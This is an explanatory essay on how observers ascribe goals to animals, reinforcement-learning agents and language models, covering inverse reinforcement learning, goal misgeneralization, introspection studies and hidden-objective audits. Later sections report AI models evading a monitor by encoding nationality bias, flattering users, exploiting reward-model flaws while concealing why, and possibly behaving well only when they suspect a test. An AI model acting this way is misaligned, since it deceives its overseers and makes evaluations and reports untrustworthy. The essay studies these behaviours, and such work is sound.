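In the first experiment, the crude rule in the last row did almost as well as the best model, because most of the paths were easy to interpret. It did badly when the alien's latest step was ambiguous but its earlier ones were not. No model did best at every task, so the formula alone doesn't explain how people ascribe goals. We also need to know what kinds of goal they consider.

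If we allow for stops on the way, we can explain any path by assuming enough of them. A man who wanders home from work might have wanted to visit every corner he passed. Bayes' rule limits this if we give complicated goals a lower prior probability. We then infer a stop only if the man takes a long detour to reach it, or if he stops there again when he sets out from somewhere else. The participants reasoned in much the same way.

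The experiments show how people ascribe goals, but not how often people are right, because the experimenters drew the paths and the aliens had no goals. Baker and colleagues also assumed that an alien could see the whole maze, which fixed its beliefs. This avoided Bennett's triangle, in which we can fit almost any desire to an animal's behaviour by adjusting what we say it believes. People watching a real animal seldom know so exactly what it has noticed.

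### Inverse reinforcement learning

Most agents want many things to different degrees, so a short list of goals is often not enough to describe what they want. In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to everything that can happen, and a computer learns by trial and error to get a high total. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell did the reverse, starting with behaviour and looking for a reward function that it serves. They thought this might help machines learn skills from experts and reveal what a natural system is optimizing.

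A reward function can make an agent's behaviour optimal, meaning that no other behaviour would earn more, without identifying the agent's goal. A reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. If Fido earns nothing whatever he does, then digging and lying in the sun are both optimal for him.

Ng and Russell described all the reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal, and then looked for one under which it beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes a reward of zero, under which all behaviours do equally well. Most later methods instead use a rule like making the probability of each choice proportional to exp(βu), where u is its utility. Consistent choices then count against a reward of zero because it makes them less probable. For example, a dog that cared about neither the bone nor the ball would choose at random, and would pick the bone three times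 running with probability 1/8. If the bone had a utility of 1 and the ball 0, the probability would be about 0.68 with β = 2.

### Agents that are bad at getting what they want

Suppose Fido wants the ball but has a β of −2, so he tends to pick whatever he wants less. His chance of picking the bone is 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88, the same as for a dog that wants the bone and has a β of 2. Because the two hypotheses give every choice the same probability, even a million observed choices would not change the odds between them.

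Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no behaviour is enough by itself to determine what a person wants. They were studying machines that learn people's preferences by watching them. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour regardless.

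The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They show that three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing and just behaves as she does.
- All she wants at any moment is to do exactly what she is doing, and she always takes the action she wants most.
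- She hates doing exactly what she is doing, and always takes the action she hates most.

Any explanation that yields her behaviour must contain enough information to derive it. The absurd explanations contain only this information and a few extra lines of program, so no sensible explanation can be much shorter than they are.

Simplicity also fails to rule out an explanation that reverses a person's goals. If we reverse everything she wants and also reverse how she acts on her wants, her behaviour stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a woman who wants to be happy and is fairly good at it from one who wants to be miserable and is fairly bad at it.

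These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that any sensible account of a human being is much more complicated than the absurd ones, though they argue for this without proving it. Such an account would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number raises the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on the price she will pay for wine. But even if they are wrong, the problem of the reversed explanation remains.

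They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't get these from observation alone. In Fido's case, assuming that β is positive is enough. Some theories of desire build this assumption in. On Stalnaker's account, a dog that is disposed to get the bone wants the bone, so no dog can want the ball and reliably avoid it. We could also argue that a dog that avoided the food it wanted would have starved long ago. This is a good reason to reject the reversed explanation, but it relies on knowing what food does for dogs as well as what the dog chooses.

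An observer who assumes only that β is positive can still get an agent's goals wrong if the agent keeps making the same mistake. For example, the pigeons that pecked at a lit key did so although each peck cancelled their grain. An observer who assumed that they usually get what they want would conclude that they want to go without grain. Similarly, the shoppers who chose the stockings on the far right would seem to want things on the right. To avoid such conclusions, the observer has to decide what counts as a mistake and describe the particular one the agent makes. Researchers have done this for some familiar biases, such as planning only a short way ahead.

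People often agree about when someone has acted against his own wishes, so they must already share some of the assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, and that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order in which questions are asked.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

We could learn much more from an agent's behaviour if we knew how it turns rewards into actions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much an observer with this knowledge and unlimited data could learn.

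A dog that always takes the bone over the ball may like it slightly more or vastly more, so perfect behaviour does not reveal the strength of a preference. We can estimate that strength from the dog's mistakes if they follow a known rule. With β = 2, a dog that picks the bone 88% of the time values it 1 unit more than the ball, while a dog that picks it 60% of the time values it only about 0.2 units more. Similarly, if people judging which of two courses of events is better make more mistakes when the two are close in value, we can infer the difference in value from how often they make mistakes.

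Even an agent whose mistakes follow the rule leaves some questions open. One concerns what it values for its own sake. We can change a reward function R into another, R′, without affecting which behaviour is best:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the state it enters. Φ gives each state a number, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. In effect, the agent gets a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving. Over time these gains and losses cancel out, except for an amount that depends only on where the agent started. So a dog that likes arriving at the park gate, and dislikes leaving it just as much, will behave like a dog that goes through the gate only to get to the park.

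The other open question concerns actions with uncertain results. Suppose that digging in a certain spot turns up a bone half the time and a ball half the time. A reward of 1 for the bone and 0 for the ball makes digging worth 0.5 on average, and so does the reverse, so Fido will dig equally eagerly in either case. If somebody then buries only balls there, the two reward functions predict different behaviour.

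Skalse and colleagues prove that this can be a severe problem. If actions have different results in a new environment, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly may be completely wrong about those actions. But the new environment also provides new evidence. For example, watching Fido dig where there are only balls would show which reward function was right. Most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar questions open, so Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several.

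One way to choose a new situation is to calculate what each goal predicts in every situation we could arrange, and pick the one where the predictions differ most. Suppose Fido wants either bones or anything that smells of meat. Offering him a fresh bone and a ball is useless, because he should pick the bone with a probability of 0.88 whichever he wants. If we offer him a boiled bone with no smell and a stick rubbed with meat, the probability that he picks the bone is 0.88 if he wants bones and 0.12 if he wants the smell. Picking the bone then multiplies the odds that he wants bones by 7.4, and picking the stick divides them by 7.4. This method can't rule out that Fido has the opposite desires and the opposite way of acting on them, because he would then behave identically in every situation.

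### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed what can happen when two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going right required the same moves. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the hazards skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

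The researchers chose the reward function, so they knew it exactly, but they still couldn't infer from it what the agent would pursue. The test didn't completely settle the question either, because an agent that runs to the end might be trying to go right or to reach the tall wall there. Further experiments favoured the first explanation.

How often an agent gets a coin can be a misleading measure of whether it wants the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. An agent can run into the coin by accident, and the trained agent's small advantage may reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any interest in coins.

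More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. Like the boiled bone and the scented stick, such training separates the two goals, but it changes what the agent pursues instead of revealing what it already pursued.

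In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. It had come to treat a means as an end, much as people seek sex that they know can't produce children.

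### Whether there is a goal at all

The CoinRun agent might have the goal of reaching the right-hand end, or it might only respond to each picture on the screen, moving right unless something is in the way. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to compare these possibilities. It describes a device by how it responds to what is in front of it, and an agent by the goal it pursues. The method calculates how probable the behaviour is under each description, averaged over many possible devices or goals, and then applies Bayes' rule, starting from even odds.

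They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. As a device, it could respond only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it. As an agent, it headed for one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. Their figures imply the following odds:

| Path of the triangle | More probable description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
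| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| To a distant balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient journey is better evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the distant balloon was so hard to reach that the triangle was unlikely to get there without aiming for it.

The result also depends on what the observer assumes about agents. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned away towards another. An observer who allows that agents may occasionally change their goals would conclude that the triangle was almost certainly an agent, while one who doesn't would conclude that it was more probably a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this, since they regard the probability as subjective.

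MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how strongly behaviour points to a goal. They ask how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal, at whatever β fits best, than by guessing at random. Suppose that cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and that the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives "towards the cheese" a chance of 0.8, and the score is the average logarithm of the chance it gave to what the mouse did, minus the same figure for guessing:

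(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest score for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues say we could give this mouse a negative score, though they prefer to treat both behaviours as evidence that the mouse's success or failure is not accidental.

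The score depends on which goals the observer considers. If we ask whether an agent has the goal of making exactly the movements it makes, any agent that behaves predictably gets the highest score, so the score is uninformative. If we overlook the agent's actual goal, its score may be misleadingly low.

The measure also tends to favour nearby goals over distant ones. Suppose running from a lion affects a gazelle's survival only through whether the gazelle gets away, and nothing else connects the two. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the gazelle's score for getting away must then be at least as high as its score for surviving. So a high score for surviving wouldn't show that the gazelle has any idea of its own future, because the goal of escaping would predict its running at least as well. They likewise conclude that if an agent's behaviour is evidence of a goal for next week, it must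 also be evidence of a goal for tomorrow.

A high score, or a reward function that predicts behaviour perfectly, also doesn't show that the agent represents the goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without looking ahead, just by responding to the current position. A full description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. But this doesn't show that anything inside the network represents winning.

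Computed goals are therefore rather like Armstrong's transparent reports about Fido. The observer chooses the terms, such as coins, cheese or squares on a grid, and the agent may have no concept of them. This may not matter to Dennett, who would say that an agent has a desire if ascribing it gives the best predictions. A realist would want to look inside the agent, which MacDermott and colleagues hope to do by applying their measure to a network's internal states as well as to its surroundings.

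Looking inside an agent may not reveal a single goal. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose its moves and another that estimated how much reward was still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. The first had learned to go in a certain direction, while the second had learned to value a certain place.

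## Ascribing goals to language models

A language model can write "I want to help you," but that sentence may have little to do with why it acts as it does. This is the reverse of the difficulty with Fido, who can't tell us what he wants but whose digging is good evidence that he wants something.

A language model is a neural network that calculates how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes by choosing a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers first train the network on a huge amount of existing text, repeatedly adjusting it to lower its loss, which measures how badly it predicts. They usually then train it to give answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. So a chatbot may say that it wants to help only because its training made that sentence likely.

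### The case that such systems have desires

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems already have desires. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals in ordinary English. In 2023 Park and colleagues filled a simulated town called Smallville with such agents. One resident's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program regularly passed the important entries in the file to a language model, which wrote a plan for the day. The resident invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their answers in its plans.

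The resident wanted a party by Stalnaker's definition, since it was disposed to do what would bring one about if its beliefs were true. Interpretationists should agree, because little besides that goal would connect its conversations. Theories that define desire by pleasure give less support for ascribing this desire, since the resident may be unable to feel anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could act from duty without any pleasure, and that we could know aliens had desires before knowing whether they were conscious.

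But even if the resident wants a party, the language model may not. The same model wrote the plans of every resident in Smallville. If someone deleted the party from the file, the resident would presumably stop planning it, even though the model had not changed. So the desire seems to belong to the model and the file together.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both language models and the chatbots built on them. They argue that the models represent the world, and cite a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules to it. Li and colleagues then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict the position on the board from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. The probe was wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty only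 1.7% of the time. The network therefore seems to keep track of the board, but this result is not evidence that it wants to win.

Goldstein and Levinstein think a model has desires only if its outputs are also stable enough that we can best explain them as promoting goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that, since chatbots answer questions and make suggestions, they have beliefs and desires. They point out that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, soon stops seeming like an agent, whereas modern chatbots continue to seem like one. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that models often become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more convincing performance might just produce a stronger illusion. These are good reasons not to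 rely on fluency alone, but they have less force against the argument from Smallville, which relies on what the resident did to organize the party.

### What a model might want

People have suggested several goals for language models, including lowering the training loss, predicting text, being helpful and achieving the aims of whatever character the model is playing.

Lowering the loss is to a language model roughly what reproductive fitness is to a fox, because training kept the adjustments that lowered the loss, much as natural selection kept genes that spread. The model's habits served that end during training, but a finished chatbot normally computes no loss while it talks, so nothing it says can lower it. A desire to lower the loss would also require concepts of training, error and perhaps oneself. A fox lacks these concepts, but a chatbot can define them and answer questions about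 them. It also does rather well by the reason-giving standard, which Fido fails. The conceptual constraint therefore can't easily exclude this desire. A better objection is that we have no evidence that the model's idea of its loss guides its behavior.

Chatbots don't generally act as if they wanted their predictions to come true, although predicting text looks like a less demanding goal and describes what the network does at every step. A system that wanted this would have a reason to make conversations predictable, for example by getting the user to recite the alphabet. Someone could say that the model wants only to assign the right probability to each next word, whatever the text. That comes close to Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanation of a woman's behaviour, that all she ever wants is to do exactly what she is doing.

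A model can't want to be helpful without some idea of people and of what is good for them. It may instead want to produce the sort of answer that people rate highly, which requires less understanding. The two goals would lead to different answers when a user would rather hear something flattering and false. Chatbots often flatter people, which suggests that helpfulness isn't their only goal but doesn't show that they have any idea of ratings. Like the agent that ran past the coin, a chatbot might have learned to pursue something that usually went with the reward, such as agreement.

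A language model can play a character whose aims are as demanding as any person's. If a user asks a chatbot to play a poet who longs to be remembered after her death, it will write about posterity with great feeling. To do this well, it has to represent the poet's longing in some way, but a novelist can represent a murderer's desires without sharing them. The novelist, however, has a life and desires of her own outside the book. If a model has nothing comparable, the character's aims may be the only ones that explain its behaviour, and they disappear when the user asks for a different character.

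### Why animals are easier

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda explain why it is hard to say what a language model is trying to do. They want to know when a model is strategically deceiving someone, and this depends on its beliefs and goals.

They adapt a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. A stick insect fools predators just by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. To find out whether the dog is doing the same, we could see how it behaves when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it has probably just learned a trick.

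The same question arises for a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalize. It might have planned to conceal its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of criticizing certain people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the task was narrow, but they say further investigation is needed to tell.

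Language models raise two further problems that hardly arise with dogs. Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scene, which makes it unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or just playing a part as instructed. A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. Smith and colleagues think there may not always be a fact of the matter about a current model's beliefs and goals.

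These problems undermine Bennett's assumptions that basic desires are fairly stable and that beliefs depend on what reaches the senses. A single sentence in a prompt may change both what a chatbot seems to want and what it seems to believe. An experimenter also can't feed a chatbot until it is full, as they could an animal.

Models are easier to study in other ways. Researchers can put identical copies of a model in thousands of slightly different situations, and no copy remembers the others' trials. If changing the model's estimate of what a user knows also changes which lies it tells, that is evidence that the lies are strategic, like a bluff adjusted to the opponent.

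### Asking models about dispositions they were trained to have

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the main practical advantage of self-reports is that anyone can ask a chatbot about itself, without special tools or access to its inner workings. But a model has learned so much about people and AI systems that it may answer correctly by guessing. Researchers therefore train a model to have a new disposition and then ask the model about it.

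In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave finished models further training, called fine-tuning, on examples of either risky or cautious choices. The models trained on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking. They couldn't have copied this description from the examples, which didn't say that the choices were risky. But Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues point out in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) that training a model to take risks might also have trained it to call itself risk-seeking, without the model examining how it makes decisions.

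Plunkett and colleagues gave models preferences that common sense could not predict. They invented 100 choosers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five features of the options. Each chooser prefers the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each w is a weight and each x is the amount of that feature the option has. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −50, and two condos are otherwise identical. A condo with 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for floor area scores 72 − 40 = 32. One with 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 5 = 35, so Macbeth chooses the second, even though its ceilings are lower.

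The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each chooser and never showed them the weights. They estimated the weights the models had learned from new choices. In separate conversations, so that the models could not look back at those choices, they asked how heavily the models weighed each feature. The correlations with the learned weights were:

| Who reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
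|---|---|---|
| The original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model with the new preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after practice at reporting other choosers' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models failed to guess the weights, which shows that general knowledge wasn't enough. The fine-tuned models' reports accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation in their weights, and for more than half after practice. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people reporting their own weights is a correlation of about 0.8.

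Practice also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. That result is harder to interpret because those preferences were not random. A model may use the common-sense assumption that most people like big apartments both to choose an apartment and to report that size matters. Practice may have taught it to put such assumptions into numbers.

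Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected or recalled a fact about each chooser that fine-tuning had stored along with the preference. The preferences also belonged to characters, so the experiment shows what a model can report about how it chooses for Macbeth, but not whether the model itself wants low ceilings or anything else.

### Preferences that a model has but cannot report

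Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models of several sizes. All of them learned the choices well, but only the largest, with 32 billion adjustable numbers, began to report its new preferences accurately. In a longer run with that model, the ability to choose came well before the ability to report:

| Stage of training | Choices matched the intended weights | Reports matched the choices |
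|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, the model acted on preferences that it mostly could not describe, even though it had the words to do so. In this respect, it was more like the envious woman than like Fido.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for the reason the reports became accurate. A network processes text in a series of layers, and the information about preferences had moved to earlier layers by that time. The researchers suspect that the parts of the network that put things into words could then use it. In support of this, they trained only the early layers of a smaller model, and its reports improved.

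The researchers then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, the parts that mattered for choosing and the parts that mattered for reporting had an average similarity of 0.34 in the more accurate models and 0.08 in the less accurate ones. This difference is better evidence than a correct answer alone, because it suggests that the preference itself helps to produce the report.

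Training can also make a model's reports about itself less accurate. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model that learned to leave certain ingredients out of recipes. Training raised its compliance from 4% to 90% but lowered its score for listing what it avoided from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model gave better answers when questioned in other ways, so it had not lost all access to the rule.

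Broad traits may be easier to report. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models described themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning made them harmful, and as less harmful after further training corrected their behaviour. The effect was clear in models trained on trivia questions but weak and inconsistent in those trained on computer code.

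Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used a stricter comparison. They tested 12 models on nine sets of tasks, measuring for example how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed. They asked each model to predict its own behaviour, and also asked the same question about capable AI agents in general. If a model knows something special about itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better. The average correlations were:

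| What the models saw | Own answers about itself | Own answers about AI in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The models did no better when asked about themselves, and larger models showed no clear advantage. The models also reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model asked what it would do mostly gives a theory of AI assistants, with a flattering bias.

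Blandfort and Pawar's result is compatible with that of Plunkett and colleagues, who had trained in specific preferences that no theory of AI assistants could predict. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates of behaviour across many situations, and suggest that nothing in a model represents such a rate while it is answering. Their result is more relevant to most questions about what a chatbot wants, since nobody has deliberately trained in the answer.

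### Noticing an implanted thought

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model notices direct changes to its inner state. Lindsey recorded the activations associated with a word, such as "dust", and added them to the model's own activations while it answered a question about whether someone had injected a thought. At the best settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

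The word appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could not have read it. Lindsey counted only answers that reported an injection before mentioning the word, so the model was not just reacting to its own output. He also checked that injections did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions.

Another of his experiments concerns a model's intentions more directly. He inserted the unrelated word "bread" into a model's reply, then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to say the word.

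Later experiments made the main result look less impressive. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best setting, one of them reported an injection in 54% of its usable answers, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" three times out of four. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such models can detect that something is unusual but not identify what it is.

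Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often called this an injected thought, and they couldn't reliably tell the prompt from an injection even when the prompt was one of the answer options. Singh and colleagues conclude only that a general sense of something odd would explain the models' success, which leaves open whether models can introspect.

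A model may also detect more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that the probability open models internally assign to "yes" can reveal an injection that their written answers deny. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which a little training enabled a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts not included in that training. Singh and colleagues would object that such training may create a new ability rather than reveal an old one. Either way, the ability to detect an injected concept such as dust falls far short of the ability to identify one's own desires.

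### Finding an objective that a model conceals

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and asked others to find it. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid revealing why it did so.

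The model went on to exploit flaws that it had only read about. Separate habits would not explain this, because training had never rewarded exploiting those particular flaws. By Bennett's rule, the idea of pleasing reward models unites the model's behaviour. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can both represent and pursue a fairly demanding goal.

Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective. Three found the objective using the model's training data, its answers to probing questions and a method that breaks its activations down into features people can interpret. These teams could check what the model said against other evidence. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. The researchers could confirm the teams' findings only because they had trained the objective into the model themselves, and nobody has a known objective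 to check against for an ordinary chatbot.

### Reading desires from the inside

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious use of such methods in *Propositional Interpretability in AI* (2025). He wants researchers to describe AI systems in terms of attitudes such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. His ideal tool, a "thought logger", would record a system's important attitudes over time, so that we could look up what a chatbot wanted without asking it.

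Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a model can be enough to tell what it believes. Suppose a probe finds a pattern of activations that distinguishes true sentences from false ones. The pattern might represent what the model believes, but it might also represent what experts say or what most people think, since these usually agree. Or it might represent something the model only assumes for the current task. A lawyer can argue on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. To tell whether she believes it, we have to see how she acts when the context or the stakes change.

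Desires are also hard to identify from a model's internal activity. A pattern that becomes active when a model recommends chocolate might represent chocolate, a desire to add it, or a belief that someone else would like it. Researchers could strengthen the pattern and see whether the model recommends chocolate more often, but that could happen under all three interpretations. To distinguish them, researchers could tell the model that the person judging its recommendation hates chocolate. If the model stops recommending chocolate, its goal was probably to please the judge.

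Friedman and Duede add that some theories define desire by a long list of typical features, including acting to get something, enjoying the prospect of it and paying attention to news about it. An observer has to watch a system in many settings to judge whether it has enough of these features. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that behavioural evidence about models is limited, while access to their inner workings is perfect. But researchers can read every number inside a model without knowing what the numbers mean. Chalmers can accept most of this, since he proposes to interpret behaviour as well as mechanisms. The audit of the hidden objective also succeeded by combining the two.

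### When the model suspects a test

Suppose agents built on a language model are taking a cybersecurity test and break into the computer that stores the test's files. They might want to steal the answers, or they might want to find out how the test is scored.

Either motive could lead an agent to break in, so the break-in alone doesn't show which one it had. An agent's written reasoning can help, because the agent produces it while working, not in reply to a question about its motives. But Plunkett and colleagues note that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what influenced a model. It is more convincing when it fits what the agent did next. For example, an agent might write about the scoring rules, then go straight to the files that contain them and leave the answers alone.

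Behaviour is less informative about a model's goals when the model suspects that it is being tested, because its good conduct could come from a desire to behave well or a desire to pass the test. Blandfort and Pawar found that several of the most capable models they tested almost never misbehaved in some sets of tasks, and they concede that these models may have recognized the tests.

The two would lead to different behaviour if the model were sure that nobody was watching, so researchers would like to compare how it behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. But if it suspected a test 95% of the time, only about 50 trials in every 1,000 would be free of suspicion. If it misbehaved in 1% of those, researchers would expect to see less than one case.
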